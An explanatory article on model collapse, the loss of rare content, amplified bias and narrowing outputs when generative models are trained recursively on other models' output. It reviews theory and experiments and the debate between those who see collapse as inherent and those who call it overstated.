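# Model collapse and the reliability of AI systems: lost rare cases, amplified bias and narrower outputs

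## How models come to be trained on other models' output

Model collapse is the degradation of generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, when they are trained on the output of earlier models. The damage starts with rare material, including unusual facts, minority groups and uncommon usages. Average scores can hold steady or improve while this material drops out, so a developer who watches only the averages may miss the loss.

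The term "model collapse" comes from a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*. The researchers first called the effect "model dementia", but they dropped that name after a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected, as they explained on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. In July 2024 *Nature* published the group's paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, which remains the usual reference for the definition.

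### Generative models and the tail

A generative model is a learned probability distribution. In the standard account, given in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), the training examples are draws from an unknown distribution, p_data. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the model's distribution, p_θ, is close to p_data, and every output after that is a sample from p_θ. A language model samples one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using the probability it assigns to each possible next token given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens.

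A corpus of 100,000 short biographies might include 100 about people whose first language was a sign language. A model that had learned the corpus perfectly would give that feature a probability of 0.001. Those 100 biographies belong to the tail, the low-probability part of the distribution. A real corpus has many such features, so the tail as a whole can be large even though each feature is rare.

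If the perfect model generates 1,000 new biographies, on average one will have the feature, but the chance that none does is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. In that case, a second model trained only on this sample has no examples of the feature to learn from. Shumailov and colleagues regard the tail as a matter of fairness because low-probability events often concern marginalised groups.

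Whoever runs a model can also change the distribution while sampling from it. The usual control is the temperature, τ, which rescales the model's raw scores before the software turns them into probabilities. This raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a higher one flattens the distribution, and a lower one shifts probability towards the likeliest continuations. Suppose the sign-language feature depends on a single choice between two continuations. At a temperature of 0.7 its probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000, and at 0.5 to about one in a million.

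Sharpening is any step that makes likely outputs more likely than they were in the data. Examples include using a low temperature and sampling only from the most probable tokens at each position. Xie and Hu point out that such settings remove rare events from the generated text, and that the loss carries over if the text is later used as training data.

### Four routes into the training data

Synthetic data is model-generated text, images or labels used to train a model. It enters training by four routes, and developers choose all of them deliberately except scraping.

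**Scraped web text.** Developers draw much of their training text from the web, using public archives such as Common Crawl and their own crawlers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists both, and reports that the company's own crawler collected data from March 2024 to July 2026. Any crawl from those years contains pages that people wrote with chatbots. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on one page in ten in a sample from July 2026. The crawler collects these pages regardless of which company's model wrote them, so a new model learns from the output of competitors' models as well as its own predecessors. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) treats this as an unintended interaction between models through shared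 data.

Developers deliberately generate training data with models because the supply of web text they can crawl is limited. A common method is rephrasing, in which a model is told to rewrite a web page in another form and the new version is added to the training set. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares different instructions, rewriting models and source pages, and uses the best combination to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity family of language models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing selected web documents. Rephrased text takes its subject matter from the source page and its wording from the model, so it is hard to place on a simple scale from human to synthetic.

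Some training data pairs material that may be entirely human-made with labels or descriptions written by a model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a code model on source files from public repositories and on derived datasets that add summaries, commit messages and task descriptions to raw code. Anthropic lists speech-to-text and vision-language models among its sources of synthetic data, and such models usually produce transcripts and captions. Labels affect rare cases because they determine what the next model learns to associate with an example. If the labelling model gives an unusual case a common label, the case stays in the data but is no longer marked as unusual.

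In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. Developers use it mainly to get a smaller model that is cheaper to train and run. The student cannot learn from the teacher anything the teacher never produces. Xie and Hu distinguish distillation from model collapse because distillation trains one model on another's output once, while collapse unfolds over several rounds of such training. This distinction holds only if nobody trains a further model on the student's output.

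Outsiders can confirm that companies use these routes, partly because the EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of each model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls for a description of scraped and synthetic data, and specifically mentions distillation. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, covers 80 summaries and names 46 models for which the lab could find none.

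These documents give much less detail about quantities. In the template, companies report the total amount of data as one of three very broad ranges and do not have to give the exact mix of sources. Companies' own technical documents can be just as brief on this point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" as part of the training mix but does not state how much of the mix it makes up.

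### Recursive training, early collapse and late collapse

Recursive training means training each model wholly or partly on the output of earlier models. Each round, called a generation, consists of training a model, sampling from it and using the samples to help train the next one.

Shumailov and colleagues divide the damage into two stages. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tail. The sign-language biographies become scarcer and then stop appearing, while the other 99.9% change little. In late collapse, the model's distribution bears little resemblance to the original and has usually lost most of its variety, so nearly all the biographies would describe similar lives. Early collapse is harder to notice, and a sequence of models can go through it without reaching the late stage.

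How far the process goes depends heavily on what happens to the older data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two set-ups that experimenters mostly use. Replacement discards each generation's data and trains the next model only on the newest synthetic data. Accumulation adds the new synthetic data to the original data and all the earlier synthetic data. Suppose that each generation produces as many biographies as the original corpus held. Under replacement, every model after the first learns from no real biographies, whereas under accumulation the fifth model still learns from a corpus that is one-fifth real. Replacement also keeps the training set at a constant size, which makes generations easy to compare, while accumulation lets it grow.

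Both are special cases of a mixture that Shumailov and colleagues write down for the data of the next generation:

p_next = α · p_model + β · p_previous + γ · p_original

The three weights sum to one and give the shares of training data that come from the newest model (α), the previous generation's data and the original distribution (γ). Under replacement, α is 1. When data accumulates in equal batches, α falls from one-half to one-third to one-quarter and so on, and the rest comes from the previous generation's data, which still includes the original data. When γ is above zero, every round adds more data from the original source. Much of the disagreement about model collapse is over which weights are closest to what AI companies do.

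### Average error and tail error

A second source of disagreement is the choice of error measure. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) defines two. Average error, or population risk, is the expected loss over the whole distribution of real data, where loss is a number that grows as the model's fit to an example gets worse. Tail error, or tail risk, is the expected loss over low-probability real data only. The paper defines the tail informally, with no fixed threshold, so research teams can choose different cutoffs.

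The biographies show how average error can improve while tail error gets much worse. If the first model gets 5% of both the common and the rare biographies wrong, and its successor gets 4% of the common ones and all of the rare ones wrong, average error falls from 5% to 4.1% while tail error rises from 5% to 100%. A random test set of 1,000 biographies would be a poor way to catch this, since it would contain about one case with the rare feature. To measure tail error, someone has to decide in advance which rare cases matter and collect enough of them.

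### Mode collapse, and three separate harms

Model collapse is easily confused with mode collapse, in which a single model concentrates on a few modes, the peaks of the distribution that represent typical outputs. Researchers first described mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators that could end up producing near-identical pictures. A chatbot can develop it during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text model into an assistant. Mode collapse requires neither synthetic data nor an earlier model, whereas model collapse develops over a sequence of models.

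Model collapse and mode collapse overlap, because a model in late model collapse will normally show mode collapse as well. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in use, and one of them is the loss of modes. The two are still distinct, so repetitive answers from a real system are not in themselves evidence of recursive training.

Xie and Hu also distinguish model collapse from two other ways training can damage a model. In catastrophic forgetting, training on new tasks overwrites what the model learned from old ones. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds harmful examples to the training data. Model collapse can happen without a change of task or an attacker.

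Writers on model collapse often conflate three harms. Xie and Hu list them as joint effects of retraining a model on its own output: common patterns become overrepresented, rare patterns fade, and outputs grow less diverse. The first raises a question of fairness when the common pattern belongs to a group. Bias amplification occurs when a skew between groups that was already in the data grows from one generation to the next. Output diversity is the number of different words, meanings or claims a model produces across many answers.

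Each harm can occur without the others. The sign-language biographies can disappear while the ratio of men to women stays the same and the remaining texts vary as much as before. The share of biographies about men can rise from 60% to 70% while every rare feature remains and the lives are told in as many ways as before. A model can also write every biography with the same opening and order of events while the groups and rare features keep their original frequencies. A test or remedy for one harm can therefore miss the other two.

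Researchers have not agreed on a general definition of model collapse, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes. They also disagree about how serious the threat is. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that collapse threatens communities whose languages have little training data, but acknowledges rival views, ranging from collapse as a real but mitigated problem to collapse as a possible benefit.

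Most of the argument is among four views, which differ on how serious the danger is, what causes it and how to address it. Shumailov and colleagues hold that learning from generated data inherently loses rare cases, and that developers need lasting access to human data to prevent this. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the worst predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially the replacement of earlier data with generated data, and that ordinary practice already avoids them. Researchers who study fairness worry more about bias amplification, which can be well under way before average scores fall. Others accept that outputs are narrowing but attribute most of it to fine-tuning and sampling. If they are right, keeping synthetic data out of the training set would do little to help.

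## The case that rare content is lost whenever models learn from generated data

The view that collapse is built into recursive training comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues' *The Curse of Recursion* (2023). They wrote that using generated content in training "causes irreversible defects in the resulting models" and argued that this would happen even if every model fitted its training data perfectly, because each one learns from a finite sample. The 2024 *Nature* version limits the claim to "indiscriminate" use of generated content but keeps the argument about finite samples.

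In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found that the settings people use to make generated images look better also make variety disappear faster. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argued that once the tail of rare cases is gone, adding more generated data stops improving a model. If all these claims are right, neither better models nor more generated data will prevent the loss.

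Most of the experiments behind this case date from 2023 and 2024. The models were small or are now obsolete, so the results matter today mainly as demonstrations of a mechanism.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error that build up over generations. The main one is statistical approximation error, which occurs because each model learns from a finite number of samples. Any sample misrepresents its source slightly, and the next model learns the misrepresentation. The error shrinks as the sample grows but disappears only with infinite data.

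Functional expressivity error comes from limits on what a model can represent. A bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks will peak in the gap between them, where there may be almost no data, and a larger sample will not fix this. If this were the only source of error, it would occur only once, because the second model would be fitted to data from a single bell curve, which it can match exactly.

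Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure. Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's parameters, and the choice of training objective both bias the model toward some solutions over others. This error would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

The errors can partly cancel, but Shumailov and colleagues think they more often compound. A more flexible model does not necessarily help, since it may either smooth out the noise in a sample or reproduce it more faithfully.

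### How a rare item disappears

In the simplest case, the only error is statistical. Suppose the model is a histogram that records how often each item occurs in its training data and generates items at exactly those rates. An item with share p is missing from n samples with probability (1 − p)^n.

For an item that occurs once in n, p is 1/n. The chance of losing it in one generation is 36.6% when n is 100 and 36.8% when n is a billion, approaching a limit of 1/e. A bigger dataset therefore gives no extra protection to an item seen once, though it does protect an item that makes up a fixed share of the data. In the corpus of 100,000 biographies described earlier, the feature found in 100 of them is almost certain to survive one generation of equal size. Under replacement, a lost item never returns, because the next histogram gives it a share of zero.

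The rare items that survive become more common on average. Each item's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, so if 37% of the one-off items vanish, the remaining 63% occur about 1.6 times each on average. Which items gain is due to chance alone. Shumailov and colleagues show that the process ends only when a single item is left, and that each item's chance of being that item equals its original share. The histogram therefore goes through early collapse and then late collapse even when the model has no flaws.

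The two stages can be very far apart. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly items disappear when every generation has the same number of samples. Their formula gives these approximate chances that an item has vanished:

| Copies in the original data | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
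| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | under 0.01% | 14% |

The time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start. Suresh and colleagues tested their predictions on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, built from the Wikipedia text collection Wikitext-2. They drew a million tokens per generation, and the share of the vocabulary that survived stayed close to what they had predicted. They conclude that common words and phrases could last for very many generations. The mathematics therefore supports a warning about early collapse much more strongly than one about late collapse.

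Other theoretical work also finds that whether collapse happens depends on the set-up. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data* (2024) proves, for a simple statistical language model, that collapse always happens when the training data is entirely synthetic. When real data is mixed in, the outcome depends on how much synthetic data is used. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that the loss builds up if every generation uses the same amount of data, but that increasing the amount quickly enough can prevent it. If the training method is biased, the amount has to increase faster.

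### The shrinking bell curve

The other standard example uses a Gaussian, the bell curve defined by a mean and a variance. Each generation draws samples from the current curve, and the mean and variance of those samples define the next curve. Shumailov and colleagues prove that with a fixed sample size the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, and that the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Alemohammad and colleagues also prove that the variance shrinks to zero.

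The variance shrinks even though its estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it is neither too high nor too low. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value. In a typical run with n samples per generation, the variance falls by about 1/n each time. With 100 samples, about 36% of it is left after 100 generations and almost nothing after 1,000. A few runs drift to very large variances, which keep the average across all runs at its original level.

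How worrying the theorem is depends on how quickly the spread vanishes. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of generations this takes grows in proportion to the number of samples, so with billions of samples the process would be extremely slow. Sampling noise alone is therefore little threat to the overall spread of a large dataset, though it can still immediately remove items that appear only once.

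Sharpening reduces the variance much faster. Alemohammad and colleagues include it in the Gaussian example by multiplying the variance by a number λ between 0 and 1 each time the model generates samples. At λ = 0.7, sharpening alone leaves 17% of the variance after five generations, regardless of n.

### The OPT-125M experiment

In the best-known experiment with a language model, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on these real articles reduced the model's perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a value of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

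They divided the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They then trained the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was the same size. They continued for nine generations and repeated the whole experiment five times. At each step they carried forward the model that did best on real validation text, so collapse could be worse without that selection.

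In one version, no original data remained after the first model. Perplexity on real test text worsened by 20 to 28 points, although the models still predicted it much better than OPT-125M had before fine-tuning. In the other version, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, and the damage was minor. These models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping that 10%.

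Shumailov and colleagues then used the first model, trained on real text, to score the later models' text. Over the generations, more of that text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, which fits the loss of the tail. But the later models also produced some sequences that the first model would almost never have generated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. These improbable outputs were new errors and restored none of the lost rare content. Someone who simply counted unusual outputs could mistake them for diversity.

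Repeated phrases were common in the generated text, so Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition explained the decline. When they penalised the models for repeating themselves, perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment, so repetition was evidently not the whole cause.

The experiment has two important limits as evidence about rare content. First, it generated text with a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most promising continuations at each step to find a highly probable one. This is a form of sharpening, so the results combine its effects with those of finite sampling. Second, the experiment did not track particular rare facts from one model generation to the next.

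All the models were fine-tuned from a model already trained on a large body of human text. In the 2023 preprint, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledged that only early signs of collapse appear in that setting. They did not test language models trained from scratch, and in *Nature* they gave the carbon emissions of such training as the reason. Critics interpret this experiment and the Gaussian theorem very differently, as the next section explains.

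### Image models and the trade of variety for quality

Alemohammad and colleagues trained every generation of their image models from scratch. Their main experiments used StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, with 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model with 60,000 handwritten digits. They measured quality by precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones. They measured variety by recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the model's output. They also used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures the overall distance between the generated and real images, so lower is better.

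They compared three arrangements, which they call loops. In the fully synthetic loop, each model learns only from earlier models' output. The synthetic augmentation loop adds a fixed set of real data, and the fresh data loop adds new real data for each model.

They also varied λ. At λ = 1, the model samples from everything it has learned, and lower values keep its output closer to typical images. Image generators commonly offer such a control because typical images tend to look better. Selecting the best results by hand has a similar effect.

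In the fully synthetic loop with λ at 1, precision and recall both fell and FID rose. Faint cross-hatched marks on the faces became stronger with each generation, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. Lower values of λ prevented much of the quality loss but made variety disappear faster. With λ at 0.7, the faces had visibly lost variety by the fifth generation. The digits stayed readable, but the model eventually produced little more than one version of each.

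The individual images remained convincing while their range narrowed, so someone judging them one at a time could conclude that sharpening had solved the problem. The result is more relevant to ordinary use than the histogram, since people rarely sample from a model without any sharpening.

Keeping the original data only slowed the damage. In the face experiment with the synthetic augmentation loop, Alemohammad and colleagues kept all 70,000 photographs and the synthetic images from every earlier generation. This is a form of accumulation, and by the sixth generation real photographs made up one-sixth of the training set. Precision and recall still fell and FID still rose, though more slowly than in the fully synthetic loop. This is evidence against treating accumulation as a complete solution, but six generations are too few to show whether the decline would eventually have levelled off.

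The fresh data loop was more hopeful. Performance settled at a level that depended on λ and on the amounts of real and synthetic data, and the quality of the first model made no lasting difference. In simulations with Gaussian models, modest amounts of synthetic data helped, because they carried information from real data that earlier generations had seen. Beyond a certain threshold, synthetic data became harmful, and stronger sharpening lowered that threshold. Without sharpening, synthetic data always seemed to help in these simulations. Alemohammad and colleagues do not know whether this holds for other kinds of model, and they consider unsharpened sampling unlikely in practice. They conclude only that decline is certain "without enough fresh real data".

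### What a missing tail does to scaling laws

Developers have long relied on scaling laws, the observation that a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data. Dohmatob and colleagues asked what happens to this relationship when another model generates the data.

They assume that items in real data, such as facts or skills, follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. Their simplest model is a lookup table that gives the right answer for any item it has seen and fails on all others. When it is trained on T real examples, its error falls as T^(−(1 − 1/β)), because more data keeps bringing in rarer items.

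Now suppose that a generator has learned from T₀ real examples. It has seen roughly the k most common items, where k is about T₀^(1/β), and can produce nothing rarer. A new model trained on T examples from the generator has the error

error ≈ T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1))

The first term falls as T grows. The second is the total frequency of the missing items, and no amount of generated data reduces it.

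If β = 1.5 and the generator is trained on a million real examples, then, ignoring constant factors, it covers about the 10,000 most common items, and the second term is about 0.01. A model trained on a billion real examples would have an error of about 0.001, while one trained on a billion generated examples would still have an error of about 0.011. Each further generation trained in the same way adds about 0.01 more.

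Sharpening can cut the tail at an earlier point. Many systems use top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. If sharpening thins the tail without cutting it off, error still falls as data is added, but more slowly.

In this theory, a small share of real data eventually ends the plateau. With 2% real data in the example above, the plateau lasts until the training set reaches about 50 million examples. After that, error falls as if the model had trained on the real examples alone. This applies when each question has one correct answer. In ordinary text many continuations can be right, and Dohmatob and colleagues point out that training on a mixture of real and generated text then leaves a permanent gap between the model's distribution and the real one.

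They also considered buying real data to fill in the missing tail. The data has to include the items just beyond the cut-off. If it contains only much rarer items, it leaves a gap and the plateau remains.

One test of the theory used a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Large divisors are rare among random pairs, and the model learned new divisors in sudden groups. A model trained only on generated answers did not learn some of the skills learned by one trained on correct answers.

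A second test used Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. The model received the first 96 tokens of a passage and generated the next 32, which served as training data for the following generation. The first synthetic dataset was still useful, but the second was much less useful. Adding 2% real data greatly reduced the damage. Dohmatob and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9 and top-p sampling throughout, so this experiment, like the one with OPT-125M, does not show how much of the damage came from sharpening and how much from finite sampling.

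### How small a synthetic share does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, made the most sweeping claim in this line of work: as little as one synthetic example in a thousand can cause collapse. By collapse they mean that larger training sets stop improving performance. Their proof concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of input features. In a simple case with plenty of data, the error is approximately

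error ≈ σ²·d/n + p²·c²

Here n is the total number of examples, d is the number of input features and σ² is the noise in the labels. The synthetic share is p, and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels differs from the true one. Collecting more data reduces the first term but not the second, which stays the same unless the synthetic share falls towards zero or the synthetic data improves in quality.

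When the synthetic share p is one in a thousand, the second term is only a millionth of c². If σ² and c² are both 1, the dataset needs a million examples per feature before the synthetic data adds as much error as ordinary noise. When p is one-half, the term is a quarter of c², which would be serious. The formula shows that a small, constant share of flawed data limits improvement, but not that the limit always matters. It describes average error and does not measure error on rare cases separately.

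In the accompanying language experiment, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on BabiStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and varied the synthetic share from 0.1% to 100%. With moderate shares, the model improved more slowly as training data increased, and the researchers expected the improvement to plateau eventually. Another language model, Mixtral-8x7B, had written the stories used as real data, so the experiment compares two kinds of machine-written text.

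They also tested whether larger models are less affected by the problem, training models with 12, 18 and 24 layers on only synthetic data. The larger models did better when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens and worse when trained on more than about 30 billion. A larger model may learn the flaws of synthetic data more thoroughly when there is enough of it, so increasing model size does not reliably prevent the problem.

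### Collapse without finite samples

In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) find a source of collapse that would remain even with unlimited data and perfect learning. Diffusion models create an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The last steps are numerically unstable, so the software normally stops slightly early, at a time t₀. This truncation leaves a trace of noise in the output. The next model trained on that output learns the noise and then adds its own.

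In their set-up, a share γ of each generation's data is fresh real data and the rest comes from the previous model. They prove that successive generations approach a single final distribution, which is a mixture of increasingly blurred copies of the real one. The copy blurred once makes up a share γ of the mixture, the copy blurred twice makes up a share γ(1 − γ), and so on.

The blurring affects some features more than others. Khelifa and colleagues break the distribution into components of increasing degree. Low-degree components describe coarse features, such as the mean and the overall spread, while high-degree ones describe finer structure, including tails and separate peaks. One generation multiplies a component of degree j by s = e^(−j·t₀/2). In the final distribution the factor is

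γs / (1 − (1 − γ)s)

With 10% fresh data and t₀ = 0.01, one generation keeps 99% of a component of degree 2, and the final distribution keeps 91%. For a component of degree 20, one generation keeps 90% and the final distribution keeps 49%. If half the data is fresh, the final distribution keeps 83% of the degree-20 component.

Fresh data therefore reduces the loss but cannot remove it while t₀ stays fixed. In the idealised theory, lowering t₀ towards zero over the generations does remove it, but in practice the instability limits how quickly t₀ can be lowered. When the share of fresh data is substantial, the final distribution also keeps much of the original structure, so the loss is much milder than the complete loss of variety in the replacement examples.

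Khelifa and colleagues tested the theory by training diffusion models for eight generations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The models moved towards the predicted final distribution and lost fine detail, especially when there was little fresh data. The researchers attribute this loss to other errors in the models that accumulated over recursive training, not to truncation, which adds fine-grained noise to images. The experiment supports the general claim that small errors compound, but it did not test whether rare kinds of photograph disappeared.

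### What the argument needs in order to apply

None of these results shows that a single use of synthetic data must damage a model. The histogram and Gaussian proofs require replacement and a sample size that does not grow quickly. The regression and diffusion results allow real data in every generation, but they require that the synthetic share never fade to zero and that the flaw not improve. Accumulation changes the theorems, as the next section explains, though its effect depends on how developers use the accumulated data. Kazdan et al. (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, found gradual degradation when all the data was kept but each generation trained on a fixed-size subset.

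Larger experiments since then count against the broadest version of the warning, that any synthetic data makes a model worse on average. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on a mixture of natural and rephrased text did not reduce performance at foreseeable scales. Textbook-style synthetic text often did, even when most of the mixture was natural. These results concern a single generation and overall performance on validation text, so they provide little evidence about whether rare content is lost.

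The histogram also differs from a real language model in that it gives zero probability to anything missing from its data. A language model generalises, and it normally gives at least a small probability to every possible sequence of tokens. It may produce a rare combination of words that its training data never contained, because it has learned how each part behaves. In that sense a lost item can return, even under replacement.

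Generalisation helps much less with arbitrary facts. If only one document recorded a person's date of birth and that document disappears from the training data, a model may be unable to work out the date from the remaining text. It could still produce the correct date, but only by chance. Top-p sampling can also exclude continuations that the model gives a low probability, even correct ones. The histogram is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens to isolated facts, but a poor one for rare content that follows from more general patterns.

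## The case that the danger of collapse is overstated

Schaeffer and colleagues accept most of the mathematics in the previous section but dispute the conclusion many readers drew from it, that synthetic text on the web will make future models useless. Their main reason is that the worst predictions depend on replacement, which they consider highly unrealistic. Their argument concerns pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from web-scale data.

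Much of the supporting work comes from an overlapping group of researchers at Stanford. They proved that keeping old data limits the growth of error, ran experiments with small models, and estimated how long total collapse would take. Other teams have added larger pre-training experiments. Nearly all of this evidence concerns average error.

### Eight meanings of one term

Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers on model collapse by hand and found eight definitions, which they sorted loosely into three families. Many papers gave no explicit definition, and some switched between definitions without saying so. The paper ends with forecasts for some of the definitions.

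| Family | What counts as collapse | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | A rapid, catastrophic rise | Will not happen |
| Average error | Any rise compared with training on real data alone | No separate forecast |
| Average error | Growth without limit over the generations | Will not happen |
| Shape of the distribution | Variance shrinks towards zero | No separate forecast |
| Shape of the distribution | Modes of the real data vanish or merge | Will happen, to an unknown extent |
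| Shape of the distribution | The tail of the real data disappears | Will happen, to an unknown extent |
| Shape of the distribution | Outputs appear that the real data would not contain | No separate forecast |
| Value of more data | The scaling law changes | May happen, in an unknown form |

Whether an experiment counts as evidence of collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained image models on accumulated photographs and synthetic faces, the Fréchet inception distance doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the images had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulation had avoided collapse, because the distance had stopped growing. Neither interpretation shows what happened to variety, but recall, the measure of variety described earlier, fell.

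*Model non-collapse* (2025) presents a similar theoretical case. It analyses estimating how often different items occur, in a setting where variance does not vanish and error does not grow without limit. But the scaling law still changes once synthetic data becomes ubiquitous, which is collapse by the definition in the table's last row.

### Which conditions are realistic

Schaeffer and colleagues give more weight to studies that match five trends in the pre-training of leading models:

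- Computing power is growing.
- Datasets are growing. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third.
- Data quality is improving, because developers filter better and newer models write better text.
- Synthetic data accumulates next to real data.
- The real share of the total is falling, though perhaps not to zero.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth trend, which is hard to dispute as a description of the web, since training a model doesn't remove existing data from it. The third trend is less reassuring about rare content, because a filter that raises average quality may also remove unusual text, as a later section discusses.

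More recent figures fit the trends, but some of the growth comes from synthetic data. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, the largest Trinity model trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a 20-trillion-token mix. The 8 trillion synthetic tokens mentioned earlier went into preparing the Trinity data, so a larger dataset no longer implies proportionally more human writing.

Schaeffer and colleagues apply the same test to reassuring results. Bertrand and colleagues proved that recursive training can remain stable if each model starts from its predecessor's parameters and enough of the data is real. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no company that has trained a leading model this way. They add that the proof gives a sufficient condition for stability, so it doesn't show that collapse is inevitable when the share of real data falls.

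### The bell curve and OPT-125M, read again

A reader of Shumailov and colleagues' Gaussian theorem might assume that the expected distance from the original curve grows because the tails vanish. Schaeffer and colleagues show that it doesn't. For a curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the squared distance after t generations is

(μ_t − μ₀)² + (σ_t − σ₀)²

Each generation estimates the mean from a finite sample and passes its error on to the next, so the expected value of the first term grows without limit. The second term is bounded, and it equals σ₀² in a run whose spread has vanished completely. Schaeffer and colleagues write that it goes to zero, but this error doesn't affect their conclusion. Losing the tails therefore adds only a fixed amount to the distance, and the rest comes from drift in the mean.

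This correction is fair, but the original warning is no less serious. As the curve narrows, new errors in the mean get smaller, so in a typical run the mean settles within about one original standard deviation of its starting point. The expected distance keeps growing only because a few runs retain a very large spread. In most runs the lasting damage is the loss of variety, which Shumailov and colleagues proved separately and Schaeffer and colleagues accept.

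They also re-read the OPT-125M experiment and report that perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. The figures in *Nature* imply a larger rise of about 60% to 80%. Either way, the models got worse without becoming useless, and error showed no sign of growing without limit over nine generations.

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that the experiment does not show the tail disappearing. They cite the finding that later models produced more of the sequences that were highly probable under the first model. This is weak support for their reading, because a model that had lost its tail would also produce more of them. They see collapse in the experiment only in the sense that later models produced text the first model would almost never have generated.

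### Why keeping old data limits the error

The main theoretical support comes from linear regression, where Gerstgrasser and colleagues calculated the effect of accumulation exactly. They start with T real examples, each with d input features x and a label y = x·w* + noise. Here w* is the true rule and the noise has variance σ². A model estimates the rule by least squares, and its expected error on new inputs, beyond the noise itself, is

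E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

The model then relabels the same T inputs using its estimated rule, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from these labels.

Call the n-th model's estimate w_n, and let e_n be the error that the noise in the n-th batch of labels would cause on its own. Under replacement, the n-th model learns its predecessor's rule plus one new error:

w_n = w_(n−1) + e_n

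The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up, and the n-th model has an error of n·E₁.

Under accumulation, the n-th model trains on n batches of equal size with the same inputs. Least squares then gives the average of the estimates from the separate batches. The older batches average to w_(n−1), because that is what the previous model learned from them, while the newest batch gives w_(n−1) + e_n. The new estimate is

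w_n = ((n − 1)/n)·w_(n−1) + (1/n)·(w_(n−1) + e_n) = w_(n−1) + e_n/n

Each new error therefore enters at 1/n of its size, and its square at 1/n². The total is

E₁·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

However many terms the sum has, it stays below π²/6, or about 1.645.

Accumulation keeps the old data, but it also gives each model a larger training set, and either change might explain the benefit. To separate the two effects, Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe suggested a comparison that discards all the old data but generates n times as much for the n-th model. The sum then becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows slowly without limit.

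| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with a growing dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
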